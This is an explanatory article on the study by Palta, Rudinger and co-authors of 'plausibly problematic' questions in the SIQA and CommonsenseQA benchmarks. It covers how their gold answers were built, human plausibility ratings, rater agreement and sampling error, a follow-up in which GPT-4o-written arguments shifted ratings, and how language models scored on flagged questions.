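# Rachel Rudinger and co-authors on plausibly problematic questions in commonsense multiple-choice benchmarks

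## What a correct answer means in a commonsense benchmark

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) reported that the official answer differed from the one people rated most plausible on 22.4% of 250 questions from two tests of machine common sense. When they read the questions themselves, they found that many of the mismatched ones were ambiguous or badly formed.

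Palta and colleagues published the paper in November 2024 in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: EMNLP 2024* (pages 3451–3473), a companion volume to a natural language processing conference in Miami. Its authors were Shramay Palta, Nishant Balepur, Peter Rankel, Marine Carpuat and Rachel Rudinger of the University of Maryland, and Sarah Wiegreffe of the Allen Institute for AI.

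A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions with listed options. Researchers score AI models by the share they answer correctly. The option that earns the point is called the gold answer, and the others are called distractors. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The format still appeals mainly because marking is trivial once there is an answer key. A calculation can settle any dispute about the key to an arithmetic test, but there is no such check for a question about how somebody will feel after an exam. How far its gold answer can be trusted therefore depends on how the benchmark's makers chose it.

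### Where the gold answers came from

Social IQa (SIQA) contains 37,588 questions about everyday social situations, with three options each. The questions are based on *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), a knowledge graph of 877,000 short if-then descriptions of ordinary events, such as "if one person compliments another, the other will probably return the compliment." For *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to turn these events into small scenes. An entry about a person spilling something on the floor became a scene in which Alex spills the food she has just prepared and makes a huge mess. A worker then wrote a question about the scene (what will Alex want to do next?), two right answers and two wrong ones.

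The team collected two more wrong answers by a method it called question-switching. Workers answered a different question about the same scene, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand, and the team added their right answers to the pool of wrong answers for the original question. Wrong answers written on purpose tend to contain stylistic traces that a model can exploit, and answers to a related question contain fewer. Each finished item combined one right answer with the two wrong answers that the right answer least entailed. This filter removes near-paraphrases of the right answer but not distractors that could be true at the same time, since a person can feel both proud and relieved about an event without either feeling entailing the other.

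In a second round of checking, five workers answered each question in the parts of SIQA that researchers use to score models. The majority's choice became the gold answer, and the team discarded questions without a majority. New workers then scored 87% and 84% on two samples of 900 questions, so some disagreement with the answer key was documented from the start.

CommonsenseQA (CSQA) has 12,247 questions with five options each, and each gold answer was chosen before its question was written. The answers came from ConceptNet. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes it as a graph of words and phrases joined by labelled links, with knowledge drawn from experts, crowdsourcing and purpose-built games. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) took one concept, such as "river", and three others with the same link to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".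 A worker had to write three questions that each had only one of those three as an answer. One of the river questions asks where a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The gold answer is "waterfall", and "bridge" and "valley" are distractors. The worker then added two more distractors, one from ConceptNet and one the worker made up, which was supposed to look related but be easy for a person to dismiss.

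The check on CSQA was lighter than the one on SIQA. Two other workers answered each question, and it was kept if at least one of them chose the intended answer. Palta and colleagues summarise this as approval by a second annotator, which is nearly right, but a question could pass even if one of the two workers chose a distractor. This check removed 15% of the questions. On a sample of 100 questions, the majority vote of five new workers was 88.9% accurate.

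Neither team asked anybody how plausible an option was. Their workers saw a list and picked one item from it.

### Common sense by degrees

Everyday inferences hold to different degrees. Palta and colleagues give the example of a falling wine glass, which most people would expect to break, although other outcomes are logically possible. A multiple-choice question hides these degrees because its answer key marks each option only as correct or incorrect.

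Rudinger had worked on this problem before. In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016, published in a journal in 2017), Zhang, Rudinger and colleagues proposed that systems should predict how likely people think a statement is, given a situation. Most earlier tasks of this kind required systems to judge whether the statement follows. In their example of a coin flip, nobody should conclude that the coin came up heads, but the label "does not follow" leaves out that heads is entirely plausible.

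Their scale has five steps. They began with an ordering from linguistics that runs from "very likely" through "likely" to "possible", added "impossible" at the bottom, and split "possible" in two because it covered too much ground. The paper illustrates each step with a situation and an inference:

| Score | Label | Situation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very likely | Sam bought a new clock | The clock runs |
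| 4 | Likely | Dave found an axe in his garage | There is a car in the garage |
| 3 | Plausible | A teammate in the army accidentally shot Tom | The teammate dies |
| 2 | Technically possible | Two friends were in a heated game of checkers | A person shoots the checkers |
| 1 | Impossible | Friends went swimming in the ocean | The ocean is carbonated |

Raters had to judge whether the inference would hold during the situation or shortly after it. The team explained that without that limit, most statements would be plausible in some imaginary world.

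Zhang and colleagues also tried the scale on the effect questions in COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), an existing benchmark that gives a premise and two alternatives and names one of them as the more plausible. In almost every pair, the official answer received the higher rating. Palta and colleagues later ran a similar check on SIQA and CSQA, and COPA did much better than either. But the conditions were easier for COPA, because each question has only one distractor and some raters saw two statements together.

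Likelihood also shifts when people learn more. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) studied defeasible inference. They call a conclusion defeasible if some further fact, consistent with the situation, would make a person think it less likely. A drinking glass that falls will probably break, but this is less likely if it falls onto a pile of laundry. Part of their material came from ATOMIC, the graph behind SIQA. Somebody who adopts a cat is probably looking for companionship, but much less probably if the cat is for a barn with a mouse problem. A benchmark question of a sentence or two leaves nearly all such facts unstated, and each reader fills them in.

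A plausibility rating depends partly on which circumstances the rater happens to have in mind. A year after the benchmark study, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 of the same questions and showed people an option with a short argument for or against it, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In principle, such arguments supply no new evidence and only point to circumstances that might hold. Arguments against the gold answer lowered its mean rating by 1.39 points on SIQA and 1.08 on CSQA, more than a full step on the scale. Arguments for a distractor raised its rating by 0.47 and 0.45. Oddly, arguments for the gold answer also lowered its rating, by 0.26 and 0.44. The team guesses that people start to doubt something obvious when they read a defence of it. Since ratings can shift this much, a narrow lead of one option over another deserves little weight.

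### The plausibility criterion

Palta and colleagues' 2024 test is based on the idea that the correct option in a commonsense question should be the one people find most plausible. It is hard to see what else could make an option correct, since the options are seldom strictly true or false. They also assume that an option's plausibility need not depend on the other options. For example, a dropped glass is as likely to break whether the list also includes "bounces" or "melts".

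If both ideas hold, raters don't have to compare the options. Researchers can show each option alone with its question, collect several ratings from 1 to 5, and average them. The option with the highest mean is the most plausible answer. If it differs from the gold answer, the question is a flagged question, or "plausibly problematic" in the paper's phrase. Ratings also show how far apart the options are, which a single pick from the list does not. If the top two options average 4.6 and 4.4 on one question and 4.6 and 1.5 on another, only the second question has a clear winner.

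The authors allow one exception to independence, the option "none of the above", which nobody can judge without seeing the other options. Balepur and colleagues note in passing that people also need the full list to answer questions that begin "Which of these best...".

Even without these special wordings, a question can have several true answers of different precision. Talmor and colleagues examined 100 CSQA questions to see where BERT-Large, an early language model, had failed. In 31% of them, the gold answer was more specific than one of the distractors. For example, one question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be, with "child's room" as the gold answer and "own home" as a distractor. If the room is in the home, the toy cannot be more likely to be in the room than in the home, so a careful rater who sees the options one at a time has no reason to score "child's room" higher.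 The same rater may well choose "child's room" when shown both options, because it is the more useful answer. Isolated ratings don't capture this preference for specific answers, so they can flag a question whose gold answer most people would accept.

That defence does not cover every example under the same heading. Another asks where you may be if you are buying pork chops at a corner shop, with "iowa" as the gold answer and "town" as a distractor. Iowa is specific, but nothing in the question points to it.

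A person who sees the whole list may also look for the best fit and weigh features that go unnoticed in a single option. Psychologists have found that comparing options can reverse their ranking. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, review an experiment on settling a dispute with a neighbour. When people saw two offers together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When people saw the offers one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. The reviewers attribute the reversal to features that are hard to judge alone and gain influence in a comparison. These are preferences about money, and judgements of likelihood may behave differently, so the experiment is an analogy rather than direct evidence about SIQA or CSQA.

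In a more direct test, Rudinger and her co-authors also asked people in the 2024 study to pick the best answer after seeing all the options. The answer rated most plausible matched this direct choice in about 78% of cases on SIQA and 77% on CSQA, so rating each option independently is a fair approximation of choosing among them. The match rate does not show how many of the mismatches come from comparing options and how many from noise in small groups of raters.

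### Three candidates for the correct answer

The "correct" answer to a question can therefore mean the gold answer, the majority's direct choice, or the most plausible answer. On a good question, all three are the same.

SIQA and CSQA also determined their gold answers differently, which affects how to interpret a disagreement. In SIQA, a majority of five workers chose the gold answer, so if a new group prefers a distractor, two small groups have disagreed. In CSQA, the gold answer is the one the question's writer intended, and as few as one checker may have agreed with it. If most of a new group prefers a distractor, that suggests readers did not see the distinction the writer had in mind.

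In one SIQA question from the study, Ash has redeemed themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and the options for how Ash will feel as a result are relieved, accomplished and proud. The gold answer is "accomplished", but raters gave another option the highest plausibility. Balepur and colleagues, who reprint the question, consider each of these two answers right in some contexts. The higher rating doesn't show that "accomplished" is wrong, because it gives no reason to think Ash would not feel that way. It does make the gold answer contestable, so losing the point on this question doesn't by itself show that a model lacks common sense.

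## What people's ratings and choices showed

Palta and colleagues sampled 125 questions from the validation split of each benchmark, the part developers use to check models as they build them. With three options per SIQA question and five per CSQA question, this made 1,000 question-option pairs. Five people rated each pair on the scale from "impossible" to "very likely", for a total of 5,000 ratings. No rater saw two options of the same question, so nobody could compare them.

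The direct choices were a separate task. The team collected five per question, and five more if no option led by at least two votes. There were 280 extra choices, so 56 questions needed the second round, 28 from each benchmark. On more than a fifth of the questions, in other words, the first five people split three to two or more evenly. (By coincidence, each benchmark also has 28 flagged questions. The second round depended on votes, and the flags depend on ratings.)

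The raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. They had to live in the United States, speak English as their primary language, hold at least an undergraduate degree, have no literacy difficulties and have an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work. Half were men and half were women. The pay was $15 an hour and the total cost was $1,052, or about 16 cents per judgement. The team considers the method too expensive for a full dataset. At the same rate, five ratings for every option in SIQA would cost around $90,000.

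These are the judgements of American graduates, as the authors acknowledge, and people elsewhere may order the options differently.

### How far the raters agreed

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. For the plausibility ratings, alpha was 0.46 on SIQA and 0.64 on CSQA. For direct choices, it was 0.66 on SIQA and 0.71 on CSQA. An alpha of 0.46 is low for any task, but the gap between the two tasks is hard to interpret because people can disagree in different ways when rating answers than when choosing one.

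The authors suspect that social situations are harder to judge than the general knowledge in CSQA. Their averages suggest a second reason:

| Mean rating per question | SIQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | 3.86 | 4.23 |
| Highest-rated option | 3.98 | 4.33 |
| Second-highest option | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Lowest-rated option | 2.12 | 1.43 |

The worst option in a typical CSQA question is close to impossible, while the worst option in SIQA is on average "technically possible". Raters easily agree about absurd options, so a benchmark with more of them gets a higher alpha even if people disagree just as much about the more plausible options.

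In both benchmarks, the top-rated option led the runner-up by 1.10 points on average. The leads varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.77 and 0.83, so the top two options were nearly level on many questions. People also agreed less about the best option on those questions. The correlation between the size of the lead and the top choice's share of the vote was 0.40 on SIQA and 0.39 on CSQA. These correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are moderate, with the lead accounting for about 16% of the variation in votes.

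### Why 22.4% is not an error rate

In each benchmark, a distractor had the highest mean rating on 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%). When people saw the full list of answers and chose one, the majority picked the gold answer on over 87% of questions in both benchmarks, so the majority choice differed from the answer key only about half as often as the ratings did.

The two measures also disagree on the flagged questions. When people saw all the options, the majority still chose the gold answer on 71% of the flagged SIQA questions and 70% of the flagged CSQA questions. The 22.4% figure therefore includes many questions on which most people agree with the gold answer when asked in the usual way, so it isn't the share of gold answers that are wrong.

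The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how often ratings and choices both favoured the same distractor over the gold answer. On SIQA, the majority's direct choice matched the answer rated most plausible in 77.9% of cases. Unflagged questions, where the gold answer is also the one rated most plausible, make up 77.6% of the sample, and the majority chose the gold answer on 94.4% of them. These questions account for about 73 percentage points of the matches. The remaining 5 or so must come from flagged questions on which the majority picked the higher-rated distractor. The same calculation for CSQA also gives about 5 points. That is around six questions in 125, though ties make the estimate slightly imprecise.

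Those six or so questions are the best candidates for a wrong gold answer, because two different procedures led to the same alternative. Even on those, a less popular answer can still be reasonable. On the other flagged questions, the isolated ratings disagree with the answer key, which could be due to the question, the lack of comparison between options, or chance.

### The problem of five raters

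Chance is a serious possibility with five raters per option. The question about Ash, who retook a failed test, illustrates the difficulty. On their conference poster, Palta and colleagues print every rating:

| Option | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished (gold answer) | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |

The average rating for "proud" is 0.6 higher than for "relieved". The standard error of that difference, which is the typical size of the error from having so few raters, is about 0.62. Dividing the variance of each set of ratings by five, adding the results and taking the square root gives this figure, √(0.04 + 0.34). A difference of about one standard error is weak evidence, and another five people could easily have rated "relieved" higher.

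The gold answer, "accomplished", is further behind, trailing "proud" by 1.2 points with a standard error of about 0.71. That gap is 1.7 standard errors, which would still fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People like these raters probably find "proud" more plausible, but the ratings don't establish it.

Ash's question has a wider gap than most flagged questions. Over all 125 questions, the highest rating exceeds the gold answer's rating by an average of 0.12 on SIQA and 0.10 on CSQA. The difference is zero by definition on unflagged questions, so dividing by the flagged share, 22.4%, gives an average gap of 0.54 on flagged SIQA questions and 0.45 on flagged CSQA questions. These last two figures are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

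A gap of half a point is small for five raters. If individual ratings of an option typically have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference between two options is 0.63. Many of the flags could then disappear in a repeat of the study, and some new ones would appear, since chance can hide a real mismatch as well as create a false one. But the gold answer is rated higher on most questions, so chance has more opportunities to create a flag than to remove one. CSQA also has four distractors per question, and only one of them has to be rated too highly by chance to create a false flag.

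Chance cannot fully explain the flags, however, because people were less inclined to choose the gold answer on flagged questions. In SIQA, the majority chose it on 71% of flagged questions and 94% of unflagged ones; in CSQA, the figures were 70% and 93%. It is still doubtful whether the top-rated distractor on any one flagged question is really more plausible than the gold answer or only almost as plausible. The team's manual inspection, which found faults in most of the flagged questions, also partly answers the objection.

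More raters would settle part of this. Under the same assumption about the spread of ratings, a half-point lead would reach two standard errors with about 32 people rating each option. Re-rating the 224 options in the 56 flagged questions this way would cost around $1,150, slightly more than the original study. The test would have to use only the new ratings, because the old ones were used to select the questions and their errors tend to favor the distractors. It would identify questions that were wrongly flagged, but finding problematic questions that were missed would require new ratings for the whole sample.

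Five judgements per item is also few by the standards of research on a related problem. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to estimate how many human judgements researchers need to tell two models apart. With 1,000 items, a reliable comparison took at least 25 raters per item when the measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's scores and people's. For another measure, which counts how often each model wins, adding items helped more than adding raters. Ranking the options of a single question is more like the first case, since adding questions doesn't make the averages for Ash more reliable.

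Larger groups of raters would not remove every disagreement. Three of the five raters gave "accomplished" a 4 or a 5, and the other two gave it a 2. This split could be due to chance, or people may understand the situation in two ways, perhaps because some think a retake is nothing to boast about. A hundred ratings would show whether the split is real. If it is, the mean of 3.6 reflects almost nobody's view, and rewriting the question is more important than changing its gold answer.

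### What happened when raters read an argument

A larger group would still rate each option with whatever circumstances came to mind. The experiment with GPT-4o's arguments in *Arguments that Alter Minds* is relevant here. Palta and colleagues published the paper, which also circulated as *Everything is Plausible*, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

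The team took 50 questions from each of the two benchmarks and kept two options for each question, the gold answer and a random distractor. For each of the 200 options, GPT-4o wrote one argument that it was plausible and one that it was implausible, each at most two sentences long. The team told it to argue for its assigned side "no matter what" and to be as creative as it needed. They chose GPT-4o after a small trial in which four people compared arguments from four models and preferred GPT-4o's most often.

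New raters then scored each option alongside the supporting argument, the opposing argument or both. Five ratings in each condition made 3,000. For the ratings without any argument, the team reused those from 2024. It also put the same task to 17 models, eight from OpenAI and nine from other developers. The table gives the average change from each group's own ratings without an argument:

| Raters | Benchmark | Supporting: gold | Supporting: distractor | Opposing: gold | Opposing: distractor | Both: gold | Both: distractor |
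|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | SIQA | −0.26 | +0.47 | −1.39 | −0.49 | −0.75 | +0.05 |
| People | CSQA | −0.44 | +0.45 | −1.08 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI models | SIQA | +0.26 | +0.88 | −1.70 | −0.74 | −0.60 | +0.16 |
| OpenAI models | CSQA | +0.25 | +1.03 | −1.74 | −0.76 | −0.54 | +0.25 |
| Other models | SIQA | +0.42 | +0.82 | −1.09 | −0.45 | −0.32 | +0.22 |
| Other models | CSQA | +0.31 | +0.92 | −1.21 | −0.47 | −0.36 | +0.30 |

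The first column includes an odd result, in which people's ratings of gold answers fell after they read a supporting argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that the argument "undersells" a very likely answer, because readers take it to mean that the answer is at most plausible. In one example, a teacher plays an upright piano while explaining a song to students, and the gold answer for where this happens is "music room". The mean rating fell by one point after people read GPT-4o's argument that schools commonly keep their pianos in such rooms.

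Psychologists call a similar pattern the weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a claim makes people believe it less. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) explain that listeners expect someone who wants to persuade them to normally offer the strongest evidence available, so a weak argument suggests that there is nothing better. Their model predicts this effect only if listeners think the speaker is trying to persuade them. Nobody has tested whether Palta's raters thought so, but the explanation fits arguments that GPT-4o wrote on request.

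The lower ratings for gold answers might instead reflect a change of raters. The ratings with and without arguments came from different people, about a year apart, and the follow-up required an approval rate of at least 99% instead of 95%. Stricter raters might use the top of the scale less often, which would lower the gold answers' ratings regardless of the arguments. The significance tests don't resolve this because they compare all the ratings in a condition with the earlier ones, so a fall for gold answers and a rise for distractors partly cancel out. The results were significant at the usual level in every condition except supporting arguments on SIQA (p = 0.069).

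The difference between supporting and opposing arguments is more reliable, because all those ratings come from the new experiment. On SIQA, gold answers averaged 3.84 with a supporting argument and 2.72 with an opposing one, while distractors averaged 2.81 and 1.85. On CSQA, the differences were 0.63 for gold answers and 0.90 for distractors. Two sentences of argument can therefore move the average rating by about 0.6 to 1.1 points, as much as or more than the typical gap on a flagged question.

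The team also found that ratings tended to rise less or fall more for options that were initially rated higher, which it calls anchoring. But the same pattern would appear if some of the initial ratings were high by luck, since a second group of raters would rate those options lower with or without an argument. Collecting new ratings without arguments would have distinguished between the two explanations and shown how many of the original flags would recur.

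Models responded to supporting arguments differently from people. Their ratings of gold answers went up, and their ratings of distractors went up about twice as much as people's did. The OpenAI models had started from almost the same gold ratings as people, so a lack of room at the top of the scale can't explain why the two groups differed. The OpenAI models also reacted more strongly to opposing arguments than the other models did, and Rudinger and her co-authors suspect that they favour text from GPT-4o, which is in the same family. None of the 17 models is newer than early 2025, so current systems may behave differently.

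### Plausibility in context

In the follow-up, one-sided arguments changed plausibility ratings. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the 2024 method, which treats plausibility as something an option has by itself, given the question. On SIQA, gold answers had led distractors by almost 1.8 points on average, but gold answers with an argument against them averaged 2.72, slightly below the 2.81 for distractors with an argument for them. On CSQA, gold answers stayed ahead under the same conditions, at 3.28 to 2.86.

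The ratings better support a milder version of the assumption. When people read both arguments, gold answers still led by an average of 0.97 points on SIQA and 1.46 on CSQA, down from 1.77 and 1.94 without arguments. A researcher could reasonably attribute a large difference in plausibility to the options themselves, at least for readers like these, and a half-point difference to the particular occasion on which people rated them.

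The experiment probably exaggerates how unstable ordinary ratings are. No one urged the 2024 raters to change their minds, and some of the arguments that persuaded raters in the experiment were weak. One SIQA question is about what Riley needs to do before using a blanket to keep warm, and the gold answer is "get a blanket from the closet". GPT-4o's argument against this answer was that Riley already has the blanket, so any fetching must have happened earlier, which is what the question is about. The argument also included the more reasonable point that the blanket might have been within reach. The mean rating dropped by 3.2 points, from at least 4.2 to at most 1.8.

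## What is wrong with the flagged questions, and how models answer them

A question was flagged when five people, scoring its options one at a time, gave a distractor a higher average score than the gold answer. To find out why this happened, Palta and colleagues read all 56 flagged questions. For comparison, they also read 56 randomly chosen unflagged questions, 28 from each benchmark. They sorted the problems under five labels, and a question could have more than one label.

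### The five labels

A question is "ambiguous" if a reader has to make at least one unstated assumption to pick an answer. The team's example is the question about Ash, who retook a failed test. A reader who imagines Ash studying hard may choose "accomplished", while one who imagines Ash dreading a second failure may choose "relieved".

"Semantic mismatch or constraints" means that at least one option does not fit the meaning of the question. A SIQA question that Palta and colleagues reprint in their follow-up has this fault, though it may not have been among the flagged ones. It asks why Cameron wasted money on an expensive handbag, and one distractor is "resent her waste". Resentment can follow a purchase but is hardly a reason for it. The phrase reads like an answer to what Cameron will do next. SIQA's question-switching, which reused right answers from other questions about the same scene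 as distractors, would produce this kind of option. Some CSQA options don't even fit grammatically. One question says that James loves to surf but isn't good at it and asks what he would always do, and one distractor is "enjoy yourself".

The label "question is not coherent" covers confusing or badly built questions. It also covers SIQA questions that fit their scene poorly, because the team treated scene and question as one text. The scene in which Riley "layered down their arms with a blanket" is a mild case of confusing wording. The last two labels are "no good answer choices", for questions with no suitable option, and "no prominent issue".

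Ambiguity and semantic mismatch were the most common faults among the flagged questions in both benchmarks. Almost all flagged questions had at least one prominent issue, while the vast majority of unflagged questions had none.

Some flags are probably due to chance, but even an accidental flag can mark an ambiguous question. Chance can only change the order of two options if their ratings are close, and ratings tend to be close on questions with more than one reasonable answer. This may explain why more of the flagged questions don't look sound.

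A more serious weakness is that Palta and colleagues don't report whether the inspectors knew which questions were flagged, or how often they agreed with each other. This matters most for ambiguity. Inspectors can nearly always find an unstated assumption behind the gold answer if they know that raters preferred another answer, but they have little reason to look if they expect the question to be sound. The team could easily test for this by shuffling the 112 questions and giving them to two new readers who haven't seen the ratings. The contrast is probably too large for expectations to explain all of it, and some faults, such as "enjoy yourself", are obvious to anyone.

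The labels also don't show whether the gold answer is at fault. A question can have a semantic mismatch because of a single option that doesn't fit. If that option is a distractor, as in the handbag question, the gold answer is not in doubt, and the question becomes easier because a test-taker can rule the distractor out. If the gold answer is the option that doesn't fit, the answer key may be wrong. So the share of flagged questions with some fault is higher than the share with a bad gold answer, perhaps much higher.

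### What benchmark makers could do

Palta and colleagues urge benchmark makers to avoid questions with several valid interpretations and to write all the answer options for the same interpretation. They also recommend adding an option such as "not applicable" or "question does not make sense", especially if questions are assigned automatically.

An option to reject a question would help most during checking, because people could report problems directly. Without it, they have to choose an answer even if the question is garbled, and their votes look the same as votes on a clear question.

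It would help less with ambiguity. Ash's question makes sense but has more than one sensible answer. Rating each option individually is a better way to find such questions, and the team suggests that future work could use these ratings when creating a benchmark.

### Nine models from 2023 and early 2024

The team gave the same two tasks, rating and choosing, to nine language models: a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two models from the French company Mistral AI and three from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each prompt included ten example questions. All nine models are now well behind the best systems, so the results are mainly of interest for the pattern across flagged and unflagged questions. The table shows how often each model's direct choice matched the gold answer, in per cent, and how many points lower the figure was on flagged questions:

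| | SIQA unflagged | SIQA flagged | SIQA drop | CSQA unflagged | CSQA flagged | CSQA drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 53.8 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 59.3 | 32.7 |
| Yi 34B | 94.4 | 61.5 | 32.9 | 90.9 | 70.4 | 20.5 |
| Yi 9B | 91.0 | 73.1 | 17.9 | 85.2 | 74.1 | 11.1 |
| Yi 6B | 84.3 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 21.1 |
| Mixtral 7x8B | 86.5 | 53.8 | 32.7 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.9 | 38.5 | 42.4 | 76.1 | 59.3 | 16.8 |
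| LLaMA-2 70B | 87.6 | 57.7 | 29.9 | 85.2 | 66.7 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 75.3 | 42.3 | 33.0 | 77.3 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 67.4 | 53.8 | 13.6 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 11.4 |
| Model average | 84.1 | 53.8 | 30.3 | 82.8 | 63.4 | 19.4 |
| People (majority) | 94.4 | 71.2 | 23.2 | 92.6 | 70.4 | 22.2 |

Every model did worse on the flagged questions. Palta and colleagues add that the drop was larger for models than for people, but this is true only of SIQA, where the models' average fell by 30.3 points and people's accuracy by 23.2. On CSQA, the models' average fell by 19.4 points and people's accuracy by 22.2, and only GPT-4 had a larger drop than people.

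The paper's abstract also mentions high variation between models on the flagged questions. The gap between the best and worst model was wider on flagged questions than on unflagged ones in SIQA (35 points versus 27), but narrower in CSQA (19 points versus 25).

These percentages fit 115 scored questions per benchmark rather than 125, apparently because the team left out the ten it had used as prompt examples. This is inferred from the scores. For example, GPT-4's 53.8% on flagged SIQA questions matches 14 out of 26, and no whole number out of 28 gives that percentage. By the same reasoning, the SIQA scores cover 26 flagged and 89 unflagged questions, and the CSQA scores cover 27 and 88. With so few flagged questions, each one changes a model's score on them by almost four percentage points.

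By the inferred counts, flagged questions accounted for a similar share of GPT-4's errors and people's errors, although GPT-4 made more errors overall. On SIQA, GPT-4 missed 12 flagged questions and 9 unflagged ones, so 57% of its errors were on flagged questions. The figure for people was 60%, if a tied vote counts as half an error. On CSQA, the figures were 61% for GPT-4 and 55% for people.

The human figures come from majority votes, while each model gave a single answer. A majority usually does better than its typical member, so one person would probably have scored lower than the bottom row of the table. Some of the gap between people and models may come from this difference in method.

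### Why low accuracy on flagged questions is no surprise

Palta and colleagues argue that the low scores suggest the flagged questions have underlying problems and are "not merely hard to answer for the models". The scores alone can't support this conclusion because of how the team selected the questions.

A question is flagged when the option people rated highest is not its gold answer. A model that always chose people's highest-rated option would therefore score 0% on flagged questions and 100% on unflagged ones. A model that had memorised a random 90% of the answer key and guessed the rest would instead score about the same on both groups.

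Real models are somewhere in between. Other things being equal, the more closely a model's judgements resemble people's, the more its accuracy should fall on flagged questions, so GPT-4's large drop may partly reflect good judgement.

Models could have low accuracy on flagged questions because the questions are flawed or just because they are hard. A sound question may have a distractor almost as plausible as the gold answer, which makes the question more likely than most to be flagged by chance and to mislead a model. The evidence that flagged questions have faults comes from the inspection, with some support from people's divided votes.

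The models' wrong answers on flagged questions could be more informative than their accuracy, because they could show how often a model that missed the gold answer chose the distractor that people had rated highest. On SIQA, a model that picked between the two distractors at random would do so about half the time. If the share were much higher, models and people would seem to share an interpretation that conflicts with the answer key, which would make the gold answer contestable, though not necessarily wrong.

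### A ranking that depends on a few questions

Flagged questions can also change which model scores higher. On CSQA, Yi 34B beat GPT-4 overall, 86.1% to 84.3%, but GPT-4 led on the unflagged questions, 92.0% to 90.9%.

In the inferred counts, Yi 34B answered 99 of the 115 questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 97. On the 27 flagged questions, Yi 34B got 19 right and GPT-4 got 16. On the 88 unflagged questions, Yi 34B got 80 right and GPT-4 got 81. Removing the flagged questions therefore moves Yi 34B from two questions ahead to one behind. A score of around 85% on 115 questions has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so neither ranking is reliable.

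SIQA has a similar case. Yi 9B and Yi 34B tied at 87.0%, or 100 correct answers each. Yi 9B got three more of the flagged questions right and Yi 34B got three more of the unflagged ones, so Yi 34B would come first without the flagged questions. That seems more natural, since Yi 34B is the larger model of the same family, but three questions are not enough to show that the new ranking is better.

Removing questions on which people's ratings contradict the answer key gives an advantage to models that share those ratings. This selection effect may be desirable in a test of common sense. But the new ranking then partly measures agreement with one group of American graduates, so its match with human judgement isn't independent proof that the questions deserved removal.

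### Newer models and the answer key

Recent models agree with CSQA's answer key more often than the people in the 2024 study did. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 CSQA questions in a larger test of how well models choose from fixed sets of options. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 95.5% and GPT-6 Sol 94.0%, both without step-by-step reasoning. With it, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 90.0%, Qwen3.8-27B 89.5% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 87.0%. Reasoning added 6.5 points to DeepSeek V4-Flash's score and half a point to Qwen3.8-27B's.

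The majority of people chose the gold answer on 87.4% of the 2024 sample. This is only loosely comparable with GPT-6 Luna's result, because the questions and prompts differ and Duan and colleagues had experts remove unsuitable items from their data. As a rough estimate, if 22.4% of the 200 questions would also have been flagged, that is about 45 questions. Even if all nine of GPT-6 Luna's errors were on flagged questions, it chose the gold answer on about 80% of them, compared with 70.4% for the majority of people.

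It is unclear how a model could match the answer key more often than people do on questions where people's ratings contradict the key. The model may have better common sense, since the gold answer may be right after all and a careful reader may see why. It may also have learned the habits of CSQA's writers, such as preferring specific answers to general ones. Or it may have seen the questions in training, since they have been public for years. All three explanations would produce the same high score on ordinary questions. Flagged questions could help separate these explanations, because a model that relied only on typical human judgements should keep missing some of them.

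### Models in place of human raters

Human ratings cost too much to collect for a full benchmark, so it would help if models could supply them. In the 2024 study, GPT-4's plausibility ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 on SIQA and 0.78 on CSQA.

By a rough estimate, GPT-4 tracked the group's average rating at least as well as another person would have. If Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings (0.46 on SIQA and 0.64 on CSQA) is treated as the reliability of one person's ratings, a sixth person's expected correlation with the average of the first five is α/√(α + (1 − α)/5), or about 0.61 on SIQA and 0.76 on CSQA.

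That does not make GPT-4 a replacement for the whole group. Five people make partly different mistakes, and averaging reduces them. If GPT-4 has a consistent misconception about birthdays or surfing, it will mostly repeat that misconception when asked five times.

The correlation also covers all the options, including absurd ones that are easy to rate. Flags depend on the order of the best two or three, which may be only half a point apart. A model that gives each option a whole number from 1 to 5 will often leave the top options tied. GPT-4's top-rated option also matched its direct choice on 73.0% of SIQA questions and 69.4% of CSQA questions, slightly less often than for people (77.9% and 77.2%).

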